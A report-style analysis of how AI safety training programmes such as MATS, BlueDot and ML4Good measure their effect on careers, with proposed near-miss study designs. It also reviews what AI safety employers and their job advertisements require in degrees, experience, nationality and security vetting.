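A programme with a lower placement rate can have a larger effect. Suppose that 90 of a fellowship's 100 participants end up in the field, but 85 would have done so anyway. A bootcamp for people from other professions places only 40 of its 100, but just 15 of those would have entered the field without it. The bootcamp has added 25 people and the fellowship five, even though the fellowship has the higher placement rate. Żurek makes a similar point about fellowships that admit people with less commitment to AI safety.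 More of these participants may leave, but the programme also has more room to change what they do.

Some programmes ask participants what they would have done otherwise. In a survey of its winter 2023–24 fellows, MATS found that 24% would have been doing alignment research independently and 21% would have had a technology job outside alignment. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose "probably", the stronger answer. People are also poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and gratitude to an organisation that paid them, housed them and made introductions for them may affect their answers.

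Ryan Kidd of MATS replies that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, so it shouldn't have to show that they would never have arrived without it. This is a fair distinction, and the speed-up can be measured. In the survey, 10% of alumni thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. But saying that MATS speeds up people's entry is a smaller claim than the one a reader takes from "80% of alumni work in AI safety".

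Kidd can also cite Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who says that Apollo Research, the testing organisation he runs, would not exist without MATS. If that is true, one fellow may matter more than the difference between placement rates of 70% and 80%. Thomas-Walters answers that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without a fellowship. She is probably right about their chances of getting a job, but founding an organisation depends more on meeting the right people at the right time. The founder's own account of whether the fellowship was necessary is weak evidence, but it is almost the only evidence available.

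#### One person, several successes

Of the 647 people in Clay's data, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship he was studying, and 72 had done one after it. ERA looked like a stepping stone, since 20% of its fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS fellows. Thirteen people had moved between MATS and SPAR, the part-time online programme, and another 13 between GovAI and ERA.

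More than one programme can truthfully count the same person. ERA features a former fellow who later became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft, and GovAI could feature her too. Clay's table counts some people more than once. Its totals for the nine fellowships add up to 665, which is 18 more than the number of people in the data.

Funders can underestimate what it costs to train a worker when several programmes count the same person. Suppose 100 people each take a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then MATS, and 80 of them end up in the field. Together, the three programmes can report 240 successes. If each programme divides its spending by 80, it will report only part of the cost per worker, which is the sum of the three figures.

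Future Academy, a neighbouring programme for people who want careers with a large social impact, claimed only part of the credit for changes in its fellows' careers. It estimated the value of each fellow's expected career before and after the programme, then multiplied the difference by its share of the influence. A fellow who went from 2 to 10, with a tenth of the credit going to the programme, counted as (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8 units. Future Academy spent $229,726, or about $11,000 a fellow, and put the cost per unit at about $10,000. The method accounts for shared credit, but the result depends on a judgement of the programme's share that nobody can check, and halving that share would double the cost per unit.

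#### Whether the job would have gone to someone else

A placement adds to the field only if the employer couldn't otherwise have hired someone equally good. None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined has published anything on this. The closest she found was a note by 80,000 Hours that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer hadn't been considering. That is close to evidence that the employer would otherwise have hired someone else, but it doesn't show that the other person would have been worse.

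This matters less to an applicant than to a donor. If a fellowship helps an applicant beat an equally good candidate, she has benefited even though the field has gained nothing.

#### Who does the counting

Nearly all the figures come from organisations that need applicants and donations. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who says she has no stake in any of the programmes, estimates that donors have given them at least $70 million. She first searched the programmes' published claims with AI, then checked each figure herself. Of the 17 programmes, two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two gave caveats alongside their main figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had decided how to measure success before participants arrived, so they could later choose the measure that looked best.

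She found that the best-funded organisations tended to share the fewest details. Kidd disputes this, since MATS has the most money of the group and publishes a good deal. He also says AI Safety Camp commissioned its outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had no strong reason to do the same. Both may be right, but Kidd's explanation is not reassuring, because it means that successful fundraising removes the pressure to find out whether a programme works.

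According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has done several detailed private studies of MATS. These may be good, and a funder, unlike a programme, has reason to be sceptical. But applicants can't read them and other programmes can't learn from them.

### The missing comparison with rejected applicants

The cleanest test of a fellowship's effect would be a lottery. Suppose mentors named 200 applicants they would be happy to work with, and the fellowship had room for 100. It would admit 100 at random and check what all 200 people were doing eighteen months later. The two groups would differ only by chance at the start, so any later difference too large to be chance would have to come from the fellowship.

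No AI safety programme has published such an experiment, or even a near-random comparison with the people it rejected. Thomas-Walters found no comparison group among the 17. ML4Good, which was not one of them, responded by publishing an impact assessment with a response rate, an attempt to allow for people who didn't answer, and a full cost per outcome. The assessment has no comparison group either, but ML4Good says it aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

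A programme that won't admit applicants by lottery can estimate its effect by comparing those just above and just below its admission cutoff, a method economists call regression discontinuity design. If it admits everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants with 69 and 71 should be much alike, which is plausible because selection in this field is noisy. The researcher plots the share who later work in AI safety against the application score and looks for a jump at 70. If that share rises gradually to 60% just below the cutoff and is 72% just above it, the estimated effect is 12 percentage points. Researchers have used this method to study early-career grants and a start-up accelerator, both of which select people in much the same way as a fellowship.

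MATS says it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list in summer 2026. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* calls such applicants "near misses", people who would have been a good fit but for whom there was no room. MATS already has most of what a researcher would need to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one left waiting, excluding anyone who later got a place when somebody else declined.

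The earlier cutoff, which determined which applications the mentors saw, would be far less useful, because people just above it were barely more likely to get a place than people just below it.

#### How many people it would take

Small classes are the main practical difficulty. Suppose 50% of applicants who narrowly miss admission end up in the field, and the fellowship raises this to 70%. A study would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the fellowship raises the share only to 60%, the study would need nearly 400 in each.

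Few programmes have 90 people close to the cutoff in one round. With 30 people on each side, even a true difference of 20 points would often look like chance, and a careless reader might conclude that the fellowship doesn't work. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling applicants from several programmes. This would give an average result, so a bad programme's results could obscure a good one's.

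Many near misses apply again or get into another fellowship, which can make a fellowship's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose a fellowship raises the share of people who end up in the field from 50% to 70%. If half the near misses find one that is just as good, their share rises to 60%, and a study comparing them with participants would find an effect of 10 points instead of 20. The 10 points measure the value of this fellowship over the next one available. That is useful to an applicant with several offers, but it doesn't tell a donor how much fellowships as a whole achieve.

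When jobs are scarce, comparing fellows with near misses can overstate how many people a fellowship adds to the field. For example, 100 fellows and 100 near misses might compete for the same 100 vacancies. Without the fellowship, each group would have filled 50. With it, the fellows fill 60 and the near misses 40. A study comparing the two groups would find a difference of 20 percentage points, although the number of people in the field hasn't changed.

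#### Objections from the programmes

Kidd gives two reasons against randomising admission to a round of MATS, besides the mentors' insistence on choosing their own fellows. The most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and if powerful AI is only a few years away, a weaker class would waste top mentors' limited time.

Neither reason has much force against a study of past applicants. MATS could now look up the applicants it narrowly rejected in 2023 and 2024, without changing who gets in or waiting for careers to develop. Thomas-Walters suggests counting who works full time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, with publications as a second measure, because outsiders can observe both. The programme would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their data this way, and should remove their names before analysis. It would also need to publish its method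 before looking at the results, since it could otherwise analyse the data privately and announce only favourable results.

A lottery needn't force anyone on the mentors. A mentor who can't decide between two candidates for the last place could name both and let MATS toss a coin. This would produce only a few pairs in each round, so it would take years to reach 90.

Someone who works with ML4Good has a more serious objection. They roughly estimate that the best three participants in a class of fifteen often achieve more than the other twelve together, and say the programme exists mainly for those three. Comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates, on either side of the cutoff, wouldn't measure the programme's effect on the strongest candidates. Such a study could show whether MATS should take 130 people instead of 120, but not whether MATS should exist. It would still be better evidence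 than anything published so far.

### Graduates of university courses and degrees

None of the university alignment courses described earlier seems to have published any data, even biased data, on what its former students do now. The closest is the Harvard evaluation, in which students described their plans before they had had time to act on them.

Harvard could run its own near-miss study. Boaz Barak's staff have the entrance homework of applicants who didn't get into the 2025 class, and in two years could compare where they ended up with where the 65 enrolled students did. The numbers would be small, and the two groups would differ by more than chance because the staff also considered each applicant's background.

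The degrees in global risk and AI safety are too new for anyone to study their graduates' careers. Britain's national survey of graduates contacts people about fifteen months after they finish, so it should reach Cambridge's first full-time MPhil class towards the end of 2027. Until then, an applicant can ask the course director where last year's students went and how many the director has lost touch with.

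University statistics don't separate doctorates on alignment from the rest of computer science, so anyone who wants to know what alignment PhD graduates went on to do has to look up a supervisor's former students one by one. Some people also reach a doctorate through a fellowship. Of the 18 MATS fellows who answered after the 2024 extension, four were working towards a PhD.

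## What employers say, and what their job advertisements require

The best-known employers in AI safety do not list any course or certificate in alignment when they advertise alignment jobs. Hiring managers say they rely mainly on work they have seen, or on a recommendation from someone who has seen it. Companies usually accept experience in place of a degree, but governments set formal conditions, such as citizenship, that training cannot satisfy.

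### Three inquiries among employers

Three organisations have asked employers what they want, and all three have a stake in the answer. In the largest inquiry, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked 38 leaders of organisations working to make artificial general intelligence go well whom they planned to hire, how people could gain the right skills, and which qualities were hardest to find. The survey took place in 2025.

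John Teichman interviewed fewer people for MATS Research, but in more depth: 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mostly about technical jobs. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman did all the interviews and analysis himself. He describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and seldom says how many people held a particular view.

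BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is based on staff conversations with managers who hire for technical research, policy and communications. BlueDot doesn't name the organisations or list its questions, and its descriptions of ideal candidates are composites.

| Inquiry | Who answered | Main result | The organiser's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 38 leaders, by survey | They named BlueDot courses most often as a way to gain skills | It gives careers advice and runs a job board |
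| MATS Research | 23 managers, research leads and funders, by interview | Direct experience of a candidate, or a trusted reference, outweighs credentials | Its fellowship supplies such references |
| BlueDot | More than ten hiring managers, in conversation | They want proven people who can work independently and care about AI risk | It teaches the course it recommends at the end |

Leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey named BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, MATS, and the fellowships at GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, in that order. The published results don't include the number of mentions, so the gap between first and sixth place could be small or large. The question may also have favoured BlueDot, because leaders who are asked how strangers can gain skills will probably suggest programmes that strangers can get into. BlueDot accepted about three quarters of applicants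 in 2022, while MATS makes offers to about 6%. The ranking is good evidence that employers consider a BlueDot course a sensible start, but not that they would choose someone with a BlueDot certificate over a MATS fellow.

Several leaders told 80,000 Hours that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can be enough background in AI to get hired for roles other than technical AI research, if the candidate is talented or has one to three years of experience in a relevant skill. For example, a press officer with three years' experience could take a course to learn what a model evaluation is, but her employer would still be hiring her for her press experience.

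The leaders also strongly advised applicants to publish their work, including blog posts, videos and software, because it shows employers what they can do. Several recommended learning engineering or operations by working at a start-up, which, like publishing, doesn't involve a credential.

### Why managers trust references more than credentials

According to Teichman, managers prefer references because supervisors are scarce. An organisation may have the money to hire more junior researchers, but each senior researcher can guide only a few of them well. A junior who needs constant help takes time from the others. Because the organisation can support only a few such people, it looks for candidates who can work with little supervision. That ability takes months to assess, and an hour-long interview is too short to show it. Managers therefore prefer candidates they have already worked with,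 followed by those a trusted colleague has worked with. According to MATS Research, they learn more this way than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

A small calculation shows how the shortage changes the evidence an employer needs. Let a good hire be worth 1 to the organisation and let a bad one cost c. If the chance that a candidate is good is p, hiring her is worthwhile on average when

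p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

An organisation whose supervisors have spare time might lose only half as much from a bad hire as it gains from a good one (c = 0.5), so it should hire anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of being good. If a bad hire takes up the time of a researcher whom everyone else depends on, the loss might be twice the gain (c = 2), and the threshold rises to two in three.

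In the invented example about BlueDot's 2024 course, attendance raised the chance that a candidate was strong from 50% to 55%, and a good project raised it to 82%. The first organisation would hire the candidate without either, while the second would hire her only with a good project. Although the attendance record is accurate evidence, it changes the decision only for an employer whose hiring threshold lies between 50% and 55%.

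A reference can be equally useless. Teichman heard the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". If half of a professor's students are strong, and he praises all of those and nine in ten of the rest, his praise raises the chance that a student is strong from 50% to only 53%. If a research mentor recommends 60% of strong fellows and 10% of weak ones, her recommendation raises the chance from the same 50% to 86%. Her recommendation is more informative because she is more selective, even though the professor may know his student far better than she knows her fellow. AI safety is also a small field, so a manager may have hired on this mentor's advice before and seen how the hire turned out.

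MATS Research therefore suggests that mentors give every fellow a structured evaluation at the end of the programme, covering speed, communication, independence and research taste (the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing). This would help fellows whose mentors are less well known. But mentors who know that fellows will show the evaluation to every employer have a reason to be kind, so the evaluations could end up as generous as the professors' letters. A programme could avoid this by sending scores to employers in confidence, but fellows would then be unable to correct an unfair score.

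Hiring by reference also favours people who are already in the field. An equally able candidate who lives far from any AI safety organisation may know nobody the manager would recognise. Managers described in the interviews what they trust, but the interviews did not measure whether the people they hired this way did better than others. Even an honest expert's opinion can go out of date quickly, as it did for the senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues twice and changed many of the scores.

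The emphasis on references suits MATS, which doesn't charge its fellows but depends on donors, and Teichman's report ends with a request for donations. Ryan Kidd of MATS guided Teichman and edited the text. But several findings are awkward for MATS. Some interviewees thought a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for assessing candidates, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. MATS had no reason to invent either point, so both deserve more weight than the praise for fellowships.

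Leading AI companies have separate roles for researching safety methods and for putting those methods into products. An engineer in a product role might have to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often without making it worse at coding or at following ordinary instructions. Outsiders can't practise this because they don't have the company's systems, and companies largely fill these jobs from their own engineering staff. According to MATS Research, former fellows have a better chance at the research jobs, especially if they specialise in something such as evaluating language models.

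### Fewer openings for juniors

Managers told Teichman that AI tools are raising the standard for human researchers. At some leading companies, teams now have AI agents build whole features. Experienced engineers get more out of these tools because they notice when the code is badly designed. For example, an agent might copy the same twenty lines into five files. A junior engineer would accept this because the program works, but a senior one would send it back because every later change would have to be made five times.

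The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work planned by others, and more people who can choose a research direction, check what AI systems produce and coordinate several systems at once. In late 2025, most technical employers still wanted what MATS calls "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Most of those interviewed thought that "connectors", who start new agendas, would become more valuable within two years.

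These are forecasts, and MATS Research hasn't tested its earlier ones. A reader who asked how well a similar report from 2024 had held up was told that nobody had formally checked, though the general direction seemed right. The forecast also has a difficulty, because if organisations respond to the shortage of supervisors by hiring fewer juniors, they will have fewer supervisors later.

Juniors can still find openings. The *Misuse Red Team* advertisement from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which closed on 30 September 2026, was for researchers at every level from junior to principal. Managers also still see a need for the kind of technical training that bootcamps offer. Someone who has built a small language model by hand is better able to notice an AI agent's mistake, even if she never writes such code at work. That benefit comes from what she learned, so she would have it without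 a certificate.

### Do the inquiries disagree?

The sources seem to disagree about how selective employers are, mostly because they had different jobs in mind. 80,000 Hours tells its readers that they don't need ten years of experience or a rare skill, while Teichman describes extremely selective employers, and BlueDot's managers want people who can "hit the ground running". The leaders who said that a course could be enough excluded technical AI research from that claim, and it was the main subject of Teichman's interviews. BlueDot mostly describes people who would lead something, such as a researcher who is a recognised expert or a policy lead with a network in government.

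Sources differ on what counts as enough experience for policy jobs. 80,000 Hours reports that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty, and counts reading widely and contributing to public consultations as part of it. Teichman's interviewees said that many strong technical candidates don't know which government agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive, and that reading alone can't teach them how policy gets made. They recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. An applicant who has spent two years reading about ministries may therefore meet only 80,000 Hours' standard, while two years working in one would meet both. Teichman interviewed fewer people about governance and is less sure of these results.

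The managers BlueDot heard from wanted a strong record, either from years of professional work or from a few impressive projects. BlueDot ends by recommending its own AGI Strategy course, which it says employers see as a strong sign of motivation, though it doesn't say how many of the managers mentioned the course. The recommendation doesn't quite follow from what the managers said, because the course can teach an experienced engineer about AI risk but can't give other applicants the experience they lack.

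The claim about motivation is plausible for some employers. Most of the organisations BlueDot spoke to have fewer than 50 staff and pay less than large technology companies, so they want people who care about more than the salary. BlueDot's post says the course takes 30 hours, which is £900 of time for an indifferent applicant who values hers at £30 an hour. If the certificate raised her chance of getting a job worth an extra £10,000 to her by ten percentage points, it would be worth £1,000, and she would take the course. If the job were worth only an extra £2,000, the certificate would be worth £200, and she wouldn't. The certificate is therefore a better sign of commitment at a small charity than at a company with very high salaries.

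According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations filling operations jobs can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but want programme managers who already know it. Fellowships mostly select for research skills, so people who want to run an organisation often have to enter the field through personal connections. Openings can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, though the evidence for this is anecdotal.

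In interviews about operations jobs, senior staff from a handful of organisations disagreed about what to look for first. Some put commitment to the mission first because they think background knowledge is easier to acquire. Others start with professional skill and assume that anyone willing to accept the pay must care about the work. They came closest to agreeing on work tests, in which candidates do a sample of the job. Employers once treated fellowships linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, as a sign of shared values and basic knowledge. As the field has grown beyond that movement, they have found this sign harder to interpret.

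### The skills in 3,654 job postings

Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations. The board tags each posting with the main skills it calls for. Research was tagged on 43% of postings, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21% and information security (protecting systems and data from attackers) on 19%. The mix varied a great deal by employer.

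| Employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |

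A posting can have more than one tag, so the percentages overlap. The four groups contain 1,700 postings, less than half of the total, because many employers, especially small companies, didn't fit the simple rules used to sort them. AISI accounts for 215 of the 386 public postings. About three quarters of the other 171 called for policy skills and only 12% for software engineering, so government AI safety jobs for programmers were mainly at AISI, in London.

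The leading AI companies asked for information security more often than for research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts very few programmes that train people for security work. MATS has a track in systems security, but BlueDot's four taught courses don't train people for it. Of the 349 postings for leaders, under 9% called for research skills and just over half called for management. Someone who hopes to run an AI safety organisation may therefore get more from managing people than from another research course.

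The tags describe skills but not credentials, so a job open only to people with a doctorate and a job open to anyone with a good paper can both be tagged "research". The board's staff also choose which jobs to list, and one posting can lead to several hires or to none. Employers fill some vacancies without advertising them, probably including many of those for which a personal recommendation matters most, so an applicant who studied only the postings would underestimate how much recommendations count.

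### Degrees and certificates in current advertisements

Anthropic's advertisement for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists "formal certifications or education credentials" among the things candidates don't need. In January 2026, the same advertisement also required at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. The two statements are compatible because experience can replace the degree. Anthropic wanted significant experience of software, machine learning or research engineering, some work on empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety research, which a course could help provide. It has also let applicants show through coursework, training or professional experience that their field is relevant.

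In November 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Alignment* and described a suitable candidate as having a PhD or equivalent research experience in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field. In June, it had advertised a related job, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, without asking for a degree. For that job it wanted practical experience with large models and a strong record of solving technical problems, which could include success in programming or mathematics contests. For a technical lead in safety research, OpenAI wanted "a Ph.D. or other degree" and at least four years in AI safety. Experience seems to matter more for the lead job than the level of the degree.

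Google DeepMind's formal requirements are also modest. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment*, required a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years of software development or machine-learning work. Its safety team says it isn't looking for one "type" of person and wants "excellent people".

A job with few formal requirements can still be hard to get. DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026) also set a minimum of a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but it required experience in a frontier AI research and development environment, which only a small number of organisations can provide. An engineer with a first degree and two years at a rival company could meet this condition when a new PhD graduate from a university without partners of this kind might not.

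Britain's AISI similarly named no degree in its advertisement for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed on 6 September 2026, but it wanted extensive practical experience with AI models of proteins or other biological systems. For the misuse team, it also named no degree but looked for peer-reviewed papers at leading machine-learning conferences or in journals. Many people write such papers during a doctorate, so an applicant who skips the PhD has to write them elsewhere.

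The AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, set more formal conditions. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission said it expected to offer about 40 contract jobs during 2027, subject to the budget. The application deadline was 8 September 2026. The Commission sought specialists in alignment, model evaluation and loss of control, among many other subjects. It listed no particular degree for these specialists, though EU staff rules normally require at least three years of completed university study for jobs at that grade. Legal officers needed a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's and three years.

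| Employer and job | Degree | Experience instead of a degree? | AI safety certificate named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | Bachelor's | Yes | No; certifications "need not" be held |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | PhD | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, alignment science researcher | None | No degree to replace | No |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | Bachelor's | Yes | No |
| AISI, biological models | None | No degree to replace | No |
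| AISI, misuse red team | None, but publications wanted | No degree to replace | No |
| European Commission, technology specialist | None listed; staff rules normally require one | Only in limited cases | No |
| European Commission, legal officer | Bachelor's or master's in law | No | No |
| European Commission, paralegal | Post-secondary diploma | No | No |

Companies don't explain how they judge equivalent experience. After a 12-week fellowship, an applicant with two good papers can argue that she has already done what a four-year doctorate would have taught her to do, but she has to make that argument to someone who may have hundreds of applications to read. An applicant with a PhD doesn't have to make it, so the degree is a small advantage even where the employer doesn't require one.

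Employers also run their own tests of candidates. For the biological job, AISI planned an application form, a screening interview, a take-home exercise, a technical interview about that exercise, an interview about communication and teamwork, and a conversation with senior leaders. A certificate can hardly matter by the technical interview, when the interviewer can judge the candidate's own work. If it matters at all, it is at the beginning, when someone decides which applicants to interview.

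Nobody seems to have measured whether a certificate affects who gets an interview. Economists often study this kind of question by sending employers invented applications that differ in a single line. If a BlueDot certificate raised the share of applicants who get an interview from 10% to 13%, a researcher would need nearly 1,800 applications with the certificate and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The 80,000 Hours board carried only about 1,200 postings a year, and the experiment would waste busy managers' time. A large employer could find out more easily by hiding the list of courses from half of the people who read its applications, then comparing whom the two groups choose to interview.

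### Why governments and universities keep formal requirements

Some requirements have little to do with how well a person would do the job. To work at the AI Office, applicants must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They must have met any military service obligations and provide character references. They must also pass a computer-based multiple-choice test for EU contract staff, though registering for it is enough when they first apply. The European Commission invites the best matches to take the test or an interview, but passing does not guarantee a job.

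Public employers have to treat applicants equally and be able to defend their choices. A rejected candidate can check whether the person hired had a law degree, but can't check whether the recruiter judged someone's research taste correctly. A private recommendation from a trusted colleague carries a lot of weight at a small research organisation, but could look like favouritism at a public employer. The character references that the Commission wants are different because they address an applicant's general suitability for the duties.

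An AI Office lawyer may help investigate a company and prepare a decision to fine it, and the company's own lawyers will look for mistakes. The Commission therefore asks for experience of compliance checks, audits or investigations as well as a law degree. It accepts a law degree from outside the EU only if at least one member state recognises it, so a graduate of a British or American university should check this before applying. Certificate courses have no comparable system for showing officials in other countries what they are worth.

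Security checks are the other large obstacle. British officials examine an applicant's past before letting her see secret material, so she must have lived in the country long enough to have a record they can check. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* gives the usual minimum as two years of recent residence for the two lower levels of vetting, and ten for Developed Vetting, a much deeper check. For the biological job, AISI required both Security Clearance, which normally requires five years of residence, and Developed Vetting. Applicants should go by the advertisement when it is stricter than the general guidance.

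Residence may not be enough either. In *Research Scientist*, a 2025 advertisement for similar work, AISI warned that Developed Vetting is largely restricted to British nationals and that this overrode its usual openness to other nationalities. A student who moves to Britain in October 2027 for a master's degree in global risk won't have ten years of residence until October 2037, so she could do well on the course and still be ineligible for the job she took it for.

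The rules are looser for most other technical jobs at the institute. AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or permission to stay in Britain indefinitely. For the misuse team, AISI required only baseline checks and a criminal record check, but strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorism check. By late November 2026, AISI had no technical vacancies.

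These conditions make a short course more valuable to some people than to others. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed had trouble finding European citizens who knew enough about AI. A French competition lawyer already has the nationality, the degree and probably the languages, so thirty hours on AI risk might be all she still needs. An equally good Brazilian lawyer without an EU passport couldn't apply to the AI Office even after taking the same course.

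Universities keep formal requirements for different reasons. A postdoctoral job is for someone who has finished a doctorate, and a lecturer who will supervise doctoral students usually needs to have one. Funders often set their own conditions on who can hold a research grant. Outside bodies also review universities' standards, and it is easier to show them a list of staff with doctorates than evidence of good judgement. Six in seven university postings on the 80,000 Hours job board were tagged as research, so applicants for university jobs compete mainly with people who have years of research training.

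Research institutes outside the universities can also have government-style rules. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asked applicants for a job in its defence and security programme to state their current nationality, their nationality at birth and their residence in Britain, because the post required Developed Vetting. It also invited links to blog posts, public code or papers to which they had contributed significantly.
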